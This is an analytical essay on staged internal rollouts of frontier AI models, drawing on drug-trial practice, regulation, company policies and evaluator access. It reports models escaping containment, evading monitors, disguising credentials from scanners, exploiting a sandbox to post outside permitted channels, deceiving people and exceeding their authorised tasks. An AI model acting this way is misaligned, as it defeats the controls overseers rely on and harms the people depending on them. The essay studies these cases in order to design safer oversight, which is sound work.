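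A company that pauses training also needs a condition for resuming it. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then paused training for a second time. Its upgrades after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The length of a pause matters less than whether the company fixes the problem before training resumes. A better rule would let training resume only after outside testers had tried and failed to get a model out of the repaired environment, however long that took.

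### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams cannot resolve the alert in that time, the tools trigger an automatic pause. This is the closest of the companies' responses to a stopping rule. Like the guideline Europe adopted in 2007 after TGN1412, it was written in response to one incident but sets a rule in advance for later ones.

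The rule's main strength is that the model stops if nobody makes a decision. In Rennes, Biotrial's staff gave the Monday dose without asking the hospital about the first man. Under a rule like OpenAI's, they would have had to withhold the dose until somebody asked.

Half an hour is a short time in a hospital, but software agents can take many actions in that time. A thousand agents, the number Kokotajlo gives for the Hugging Face breach, would take 180,000 actions in 30 minutes if each acted once every ten seconds. Anthropic's new tool responds sooner because it scans a model's actions as the model works. It blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, then ends the task and alerts a human.

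An immediate block limits the damage but interrupts harmless work whenever the alarm is false. OpenAI's half hour lets people dismiss false alarms first. A company could block apparent escapes at once and allow 30 minutes to review signs that are harder to interpret. European drug regulators similarly set different thresholds for serious and severe reactions.

OpenAI's half hour begins when the software detects something, so the rule does not cover conduct the software misses, such as the website hacks that Anthropic found only in old records. Staff could also defeat the rule by closing alerts too readily, as the Azure team did when it had a correct block lifted.

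The pause must also work when the tools trigger it. TechSpot reported that a kill switch failed in OpenAI's September incident. Drug trials have no real equivalent of this problem, because a nurse who withholds a dose knows the volunteer has not received it. An AI company should test its shutdown controls before giving a new model to anyone, and again each time it expands the model's permissions.

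### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

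OpenAI seems to have set its condition before it had the result, since Jain measured the model against the company's own standards. After the GPT-4o episode in 2025, OpenAI had committed to treating deception as a reason to block a release. Outsiders could confirm that the condition came first only if they could see the standards and the date OpenAI adopted them.

The decision stopped a public release, but that alone does not prevent staff from using the model. A model that deceives people and exceeds its authority is at least as dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to source code and training systems. An alignment result bad enough to block a release should therefore also block wider internal use, unless the company can show that its internal controls address the fault.

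### What Anthropic delayed

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic had taken on its own, including four separate delays.

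| What Anthropic delayed | For how long |
|---|---|
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| General release of new frontier models | Until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory |
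| Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days after training |

The delay to full internal deployment most resembles a staged rollout, because Anthropic limited the model's use before widening it. In the sentence CyberScoop quotes, Amodei does not name the model or say how many staff could use it, what they found, or what result would have kept the limits in place. Those details would help show whether an intermediate stage catches the kind of misbehaviour that the 24-hour test of Mythos Preview missed.

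Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic delayed this stage because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic set the requirement before the exposure began, as a drug trial does, but its own leaders judge whether the company has met it.

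A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real. Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. There is some evidence that the company used the time well. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR and two other organisations, SecureBio and Accenture, now have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They could check whether a delay was real if that access extends to the company's training schedule.

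### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's new waiting period lasts 14 days and starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It can still use the model for safety and security work, as *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes. The wording also does not rule out other uses, such as writing code for products. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

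Unlike the observation period in a drug trial, Anthropic's rule lets any number of staff use the model on the first day, as long as they don't use it to improve its successors. A new model could therefore repeat Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, such as searching for credentials, during safety or product work in its first two weeks.

The rule covers the development of a model's successors, where sabotage could do the most lasting damage, and 14 days gives staff and outside evaluators some time to detect a tendency to sabotage before the model is used for that work. But the commitment, as Häggström quotes it, does not make the model's use in research depend on what they find.

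It is also unclear which model versions and which kinds of work the wait covers. Anthropic has previously let staff use early snapshots of a model while training continued, and a wait that starts after training may not cover them. Capabilities research overlaps with other work, so a safety researcher who uses the new model to build a faster testing system may also speed up the next model's development.

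*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), from earlier in November, proposes something closer to a true observation period. A company would send an auditor a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of a snapshot's exact weights, and for a fixed number of days afterward could use the snapshot only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that arise in long tasks or among large groups of agents, take longer to surface in more capable models.

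The hash would let the auditor check that the model staff later receive is the one the company tested. This is an improvement, because Mythos Preview changed repeatedly after its single test window. The company could continue training during the wait. Annawang fears that companies would otherwise submit fewer snapshots for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

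Like Anthropic's 24-hour window, this wait would be used for testing, so misbehaviour that appears only in ordinary work could go unnoticed unless a stage of limited real use followed.

### The proposed legal waiting period

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer version of the wait on all frontier AI companies. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models.

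The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Amodei describes this as a spectrum. At one end are jobs that AI models have done for years, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. The wait means regulators don't have to decide how much automation is too much. Companies can automate research as much as they like with older models, but they must wait before using each new model for it.

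Some evidence supports the concern. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic had also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock, 2026). Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The proposed wait would similarly slow AI development even if nobody examined the new model, whereas an observation period is useful only if someone examines it.

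The two purposes also require waits of different lengths. A wait meant to slow development has to delay the company's research, because that delay is the intended benefit. An observation period needs to last only long enough for a harm to appear and for reviewers to recognise it. Fourteen days might be enough to find a model that grabs credentials in its first week of work, but far too short to slow an industry.

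Amodei also proposes that companies be required to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or deploy it internally, and that the government be able to block either step if the risk to the public is unacceptable. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports both measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), but warns that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Agreeing on stopping rules before a model's first use would not remove those judgements, but some would be made earlier, when less money was at stake.

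### How much time the waits would buy

The AI Futures Project likes the idea of a waiting period but considers 60 to 90 days too short. Lifland reports estimates of how much different waiting periods would delay two milestones, and Gould and Bostock estimate the effect on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Length of each wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
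|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their broad agreement with Lifland's estimates is not independent confirmation.

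The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström's simpler calculation assumes six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, so 14-day waits would delay progress by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, 60-day waits would delay it by 360 days, compared with the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's model. This shows how much the continued work matters, though some of the difference may come from the number of generations in their model.

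In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the delay.

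The AI Futures Project still sees value in the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a company practise the method. It would prefer to cap the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. It believes making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

### The cost of waiting alone

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers even a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

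RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to argue against one company stopping alone. In the example, a company believes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the company develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, which every competitor has a motive to believe. It also applies to dropping out of the race rather than to a short pause. A 14-day wait uses up only about 15% of a three-month lead, even if all research stops during it.

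Häggström rejects the argument altogether. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

The argument rests on Amodei's strategy of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads and rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though he thinks the example has less force. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic could wait longer than its 14 days and still set an example, even if it lost more of its lead.

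A legal waiting period would reduce the problem among American companies, since all of them would lose the same number of days. It would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by the 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimate, the delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead.

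## What laws and company policies require before internal use

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted the pauses and waits of 2026 voluntarily. The main AI rules in California, New York and the European Union all cover internal use to some extent, but none requires a company to begin with a small group or wait for a set time. They mainly require companies to assess risks and report on them. Only the European code has something like a stopping rule, and it lets each company write its own.

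The table compares California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in 2025, with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. The table largely follows Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the company must assess | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Catastrophic risk from internal use | Systemic risk throughout the model's life |
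| When it must review that risk | When deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house | When deciding to use a model "extensively" in-house | During development and use, and again after material changes |
| Routine reports | Confidential summary every three months to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary every three months to an office in the Department of Financial Services | General safety framework to EU regulators, but no detailed report on a model that stays in-house |
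| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report, even for an unreleased model |
| Group size or waiting period | None | None | None |
| Stopping rule | None | None | Company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable |

### What the state laws leave open

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a transparency report before its own staff start using one. Separate provisions require a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses the catastrophic risks of using its models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review those assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally", which is the closest either law comes to requiring a check before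 wide internal access.

Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the threshold could depend on how long or how heavily staff use a model, how many systems it connects to, or how much the company relies on its work. A small first group would probably fall below any such threshold, so a company could run a sentinel stage first and use the results in its formal review. But it could also widen access gradually and never reach a point where the review was clearly due.

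The quarterly summaries may come too late to matter. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If a summary is due every 13 weeks and a six-week period of internal use starts at a random point in that cycle, there is a 46% chance (6/13) that a summary falls due during it. California also lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted. The summaries need not include test results or incident logs, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to verify them.

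The laws also concern only catastrophic risk. Anthropic's (2026) proposals for lawmakers, which draw on the state definitions, describe this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to significant death, injury or damage. Many of the Mythos Preview incidents, such as the model shutting down colleagues' jobs, would probably fall well short of that. A company could therefore obey both laws without reporting the kind of early misbehaviour that a staged rollout might reveal.

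Each state has one safeguard that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model there, so regulators know which companies to question. California protects employees who work on critical risks if they report concerns, because they may be the only people who notice problems with an unreleased model.

Illinois has since enacted a law that also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California has companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Those checks are still the weak part of the approach for internal use.

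### What the European rules add

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that do operational work inside a company in the EU, because giving a model tools and access makes it part of a system. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt this covers models that speed up commercial AI development. These boundaries were untested when they wrote in January 2026.

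A company that signs the Code of Practice must write down its criteria for acceptable systemic risk. It may keep developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles a stopping rule in a drug trial, but the company chooses the criteria and decides whether a model meets them. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could treat internal use as less risky and apply weaker safeguards to it.

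The code also resembles dose escalation more closely than the state laws do. A company that signs it must re-evaluate a model after significant changes in computing power or "affordances", such as access to new tools. But the company decides whether a change is large enough to undermine its earlier safety argument. It could grant a model ten new permissions one by one, judge each too minor to matter, and end up with a far more powerful agent than the one it tested. A drug protocol guards against this by limiting both the size of each dose increase and the maximum exposure.

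Retraining creates a similar problem under the state laws. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and retrains it daily through February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change met the company's own criteria for disclosure.

Regulators can sometimes demand more information, but they must first know there is something to ask about. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights. It would also ban deploying a model without complying, but the ban would apply only once the model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model in-house for years without triggering it.

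### What company frameworks require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives the company 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The relevant risks are serious misalignment and the automation of research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, which may be after staff have begun using the model. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview, the analysis would have been due only 12 days before the public announcement, even if Anthropic had made the determination on the first day of internal use.

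Anthropic must also publish a broader risk report every three to six months. In it, the company reviews whether its earlier decisions to use riskier models internally still look reasonable. That could improve later decisions, but it does not protect anyone during the rollout under review.

The policy does not specify a first group or a waiting period. Its closest thing to a stopping condition depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Amodei believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may seldom be met. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait separately, in November.

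OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that, under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" capability level, or is expected to, needs additional safeguards during development, whether or not the company releases it. In that answer, OpenAI did not mention any check before internal use of less capable models.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the framework's thresholds for AI research ability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. Reviewing a model before wide use is closer to drug trial practice than publishing an analysis afterwards, but "large-scale" is as open to interpretation as "extensively" in the state laws. The revision did not set a group size or a waiting period either.

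### What companies said in 2025

In July 2025 and again in November, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies about internal deployment. In July, xAI said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. The only safeguard it reported was keeping records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had formal requirements, though they were less strict than those for external deployment, and said it analysed all internal use for abnormal activity.

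In November, the institute asked companies when outside testers had finished their safety tests. One said the testers had finished before broad internal deployment. Another said they had finished only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and hacking ability by then. A third said they had finished after deployment.

The third company was apparently OpenAI, which the institute urged in 2026 to evaluate risks before broad internal use. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers received both early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. Early access helps testers, but their findings cannot affect the decision to give staff the model if most staff already have it when testing ends.

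The companies' answers are self-reported. The questions included no option for a small first group or a waiting period, so the answers do not show whether any company used either.

Practice has changed considerably since then, most notably with Anthropic's 24-hour test and OpenAI's 30-minute rule. OpenAI's policy on Critical models has also become more relevant. The company said in 2025 that it had no such models, but Astra may have reached that level in 2026.

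### Who authorises the first exposure

TeGenero could not give TGN1412 to anyone until Britain's medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. A drug company also needs new approval to change its protocol substantially, and the European guideline requires a formal amendment even to shorten a review between doses. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies in the United States submit detailed protocols and results to the FDA before and during testing.

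At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed. They then inform the board, whose approval of a risk report is needed only if the case for proceeding relies heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. When the policy requires an outside review, the reviewer receives the report after the two officers have approved it.

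The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it issued four revisions between April and July 2026. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, since investigators in the Duchenne gene therapy trial also amended their protocol repeatedly as they learned more. Unlike the trial's amendments, though, Anthropic's changes don't need the agreement of an outside body.

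Outside approval did not prevent the disasters in London and Rennes. In London, neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the plan to dose eight volunteers within two hours. Approval is useful because it commits a company to a plan before the first exposure and gives someone else the power to refuse, but it works only if the reviewers ask the right questions.

Anthropic suggested in June that a government agency might have some of this power. The agency could ban further deployments, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use, if a company skipped a required evaluation or an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. But it would mostly act on reports about models the company had already deployed, so it would not authorise their first internal use. Amodei's November proposal, under which the government could block internal deployment, is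 closer to the system for drugs.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot do

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work inside the companies with some of the access that employees have. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

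In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models have tried to undermine the company's controls, including during internal use.

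Evaluators with this access could check whether a company follows its own staging plan, such as whether Anthropic's researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. They can also tell the public about problems that would otherwise stay inside the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

However, the developer can withhold much of the evidence from publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. These terms were an improvement on those in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6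 Sol.

OpenAI's new terms also restrict Apollo, which may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

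A small team also cannot read everything a model writes. Suppose six evaluators each read 200 completions a day, 1,200 in total. If the model misbehaves in one completion in 10,000, they would need 25 days to read the roughly 30,000 completions required for a 95% chance of seeing a case. In practice, evaluators must rely on the company's monitoring software to choose what they read, so they also need to test how much it misses. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for a test of this kind.

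Critics also question how independent the evaluators are. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. METR disclosed these ties itself. They are a good reason to use several evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends this and also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.

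Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has within the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. An embedded evaluator is therefore more like an outside expert advising the group that reviews a drug trial's data between doses than like the regulator that approves the trial. A company could give evaluators more influence by stating in its rollout plan that access cannot widen until they have reported.

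PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a December proposal to station independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. If the bill passes, these companies will no longer be legally free to send auditors away. A separate bill, SB 27, would delay the use of new models in AI research, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026).

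## What carries over from drug trials, with a worked rollout schedule

No law sets the group sizes, waits or stopping rules for a staged internal rollout, so a company has to choose its own. Drug trials are more useful for the reasoning behind these choices than for the numbers. A day between volunteers suits a drug that acts within hours, but an AI agent may misbehave only after tens of thousands of requests, or during a task that lasts days.

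### The cases compared

| Case | Speed of the harm | Frequency | First users or patients | Wait before wider exposure | Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412, 2006 | Pain within 95 minutes | 6 of 6 on the drug | Six volunteers in turn | Ten minutes | None took effect during dosing | Missed |
| BIA 10-2474, 2016 | Fifth day | 5 of 6 at 50 mg a day | Six volunteers on the same day | None within the cohort | Covered only dose increases | Missed |
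| Duchenne gene therapy, from 2018 | One death after six days | Serious events in 5 of 19 at the high dose | One boy | At least six weeks | One serious event paused enrolment | Investigators improved the treatment, but one patient died |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Immediate | Widespread among Windows machines that received it | All customers together | None | None | Missed, and 8.5 million devices crashed |
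| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Visible within days | Not published | Expert testers and a few users | Not published | None for general behaviour | Testers sensed it, but OpenAI released the update |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Emerged over weeks of real work | Below 1 in 10,000 completions for the commonest kinds | Small testing group | 24 hours | None described | Testers caught skill at evading monitors but missed reckless actions |
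| OpenAI's long-task model, 2026 | About an hour in one case | Not published | Limited group of staff | Not published | None described | Caught during limited use |

In London and Rennes, the wait was shorter than the time the harm took to appear. Bonate and colleagues consider it unclear whether a sentinel would have helped in Rennes. With Mythos Preview, the small group produced too little work to reveal rare behaviour. With GPT-4o, no rule required anyone to act on the testers' doubts.

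Giving the gene therapy and OpenAI's long-task model to a few people first led to useful changes in both cases. Pfizer's investigators doubled the minimum steroid dose, and OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring before restoring access. Both accounts come from the developers, who had reason to present the pauses as successes. But both developers were able to pause while few people had the treatment or the model.

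### How long a small group would need

Suppose 20 staff each make 200 completions a day with a new model, or 4,000 in total. Assume that every completion has the same small chance of misbehaviour, that completions are independent, and that monitoring detects every case. By the rule of three, the group would need about 30,000 completions, or 7.5 days of use, for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 completions.

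The table extends this to larger groups and to a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions. The two rates are the upper limits Anthropic gave for how often Mythos Preview gets around restrictions and how often it is clearly dishonest. The last column assumes staff keep using the model during a three-day review of the first case.

| Staff | Completions a day | Time to reveal a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | Time to reveal a 1-in-500,000 behaviour | Further 1-in-10,000 events during review |
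|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,000 | 7.5 days | 375 days | 1.2 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 18 hours | 37.5 days | 12 |
| 2,000 | 400,000 | 1.8 hours | 3.75 days | 120 |

A large group reveals the problem much sooner, but the average number of events before anyone notices is the same for every group. Staging reduces the number of events after that. In three days, 20 staff produce 12,000 completions and about 1.2 further events, while 2,000 staff produce 1.2 million completions and about 120 further events.

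The benefit of a small first group therefore depends on how fast the company responds. If 2,000 staff used the model and software paused it 30 minutes after the first event, only about 0.8 further events would occur, fewer than with 20 staff and a three-day review. A company with a fast, reliable automatic pause therefore needs a small first group less. But software can pause the model only for behaviour it can detect, and a new model's unfamiliar failures are the most likely to need days of human study.

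A small group also keeps the reviewers' work manageable. If each person generates 200 completions a day, monitoring wrongly flags one in 1,000, and each alert takes 15 minutes to check, then 20 staff would create one hour of checking a day. With 2,000 staff it would be 100 hours, or work for 12 or 13 full-time reviewers. A large company could assign that many people, since Constantin reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. But the reviewers would have to learn how a new model behaves while checking 400 false alerts a day.

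No company will wait 375 days. A small group can reveal behaviour that occurs once in thousands of completions, but the company must keep monitoring the model after everyone has it to find much rarer behaviour.

### When the assumptions fail

Misbehaviour tends to come in clusters. An agent that has found a way around a restriction may use it repeatedly in the same session, so five bad completions may amount to a single event. Monitoring also misses things. If *p* is the share of completions that are bad, *c* is the average number of bad completions in an affected session, *q* is the share of affected sessions that monitoring catches, and *N* is the number of completions a day, the wait for a 95% chance of detection is approximately

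3*c* / (*pqN*).

This gives the original 7.5 days when *c* and *q* both equal 1. If bad completions occur in groups of five and monitoring catches half of the affected sessions, the wait becomes 75 days.

For some traffic, *q* can be zero. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters, and the logging of anything they flagged, on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The filters were off there from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. These filters are meant to detect misuse by people, not misbehaviour by models, but if a similar fault disabled a rollout's monitoring, a wait of any length would be useless. Before the first stage, staff should plant some known violations and check that the alerts reach a reviewer.

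OpenAI tested its rebuilt monitoring in a similar way, by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which its long-task model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. A company could use such replays to estimate *q*, though only for kinds of misbehaviour it has already seen.

### Permissions and task length as the dose

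Drug investigators raise the dose in milligrams. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to dose is what the agent may do and how long it may work before a person checks its work. The number of staff using the agent is more like cohort size, because adding users gives more people the same dose.

OpenAI's experience shows why the dose should include task length. In one test, staff told the long-task model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked this, so it spent an hour finding a weakness to get around it, whereas earlier models had given up. A trial limited to half-hour tasks would probably have missed this behavior.

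In another case, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, and it also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. A model may therefore be like the drug BIA 10-2474, harmless at first and causing trouble only as use continues.

Permissions are harder to rank than doses, because there is no general way to tell whether reading all of a company's source code is a larger dose than posting to the internet. A company can still rank them roughly by the worst the model could do with each and whether staff could undo it. At the starting level, a bad mistake should take no more than an afternoon to fix. This follows the logic of starting a drug below the dose that has any effect in people.

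A clean record at one level of permissions is also weak evidence that the next level is safe. CrowdStrike's four earlier rules worked because none of them used the field that caused the crash. Each new level therefore needs its own small first group, even if the whole company already uses the model at the level below.

### A possible schedule

The schedule below uses three levels of permissions for a company with 2,000 staff who would use the model:

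- Narrow: the model reads and edits copies of code in a sandbox with no internet access, on tasks of up to an hour.
- Medium: it also runs programs and uses temporary credentials for a few internal systems, on tasks of up to a day.
- Broad: it changes live systems without a person approving each step, on tasks of up to a week.

Each level starts with 20 people and grows no more than tenfold at a time. The counts include staff who also have broader permissions.

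| Stage | Minimum wait | Staff with narrow permissions | Staff with medium permissions | Staff with broad permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 days | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 days | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 days | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 4 | 7 days | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 5 | Monitoring continues | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In eight days, 20 people can produce 32,000 completions. Stage 3 lasts longer so that they can run two week-long tasks, one after the other. With a three-day review after each of the first four stages, all staff would have the model with narrow permissions after 22 days and with broad permissions after 49.

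By then, staff would have produced 336,000 completions with broad permissions, not counting use during reviews. A 1-in-10,000 behaviour would almost certainly have appeared, but a 1-in-500,000 behaviour would have had only about a 49% chance of appearing. If a behaviour had not appeared, its rate would probably be below 1 in 112,000. With everyone using the model, a behaviour just under that limit would still occur three or four times a day, so monitoring needs to stay as strict in stage 5 as in stage 1.

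The schedule also needs a limit on what the model may do, like the maximum exposure in a drug protocol. None of the five stages lets the model manage access controls, or write the training data and safety tests for its successor. Sabotage in that work might not show for months, so seven weeks without an incident would be weak evidence against it. A company should decide separately, with outside evaluators, whether to let the model do this work.

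If the company retrains the model during the rollout, the new version should go back to 20 people at the broadest level already in use. Everyone else can keep the old version, so repeating this step takes little work.

### Stopping rules for the schedule

European regulators halt dosing in healthy volunteers after one serious reaction. A similar rule for a model would suspend it for everyone after a single confirmed case in which it:

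- enters a system outside the company without authorisation;
- uses a credential that nobody gave it;
- conceals a violation or interferes with monitoring;
- tries to copy its own weights.

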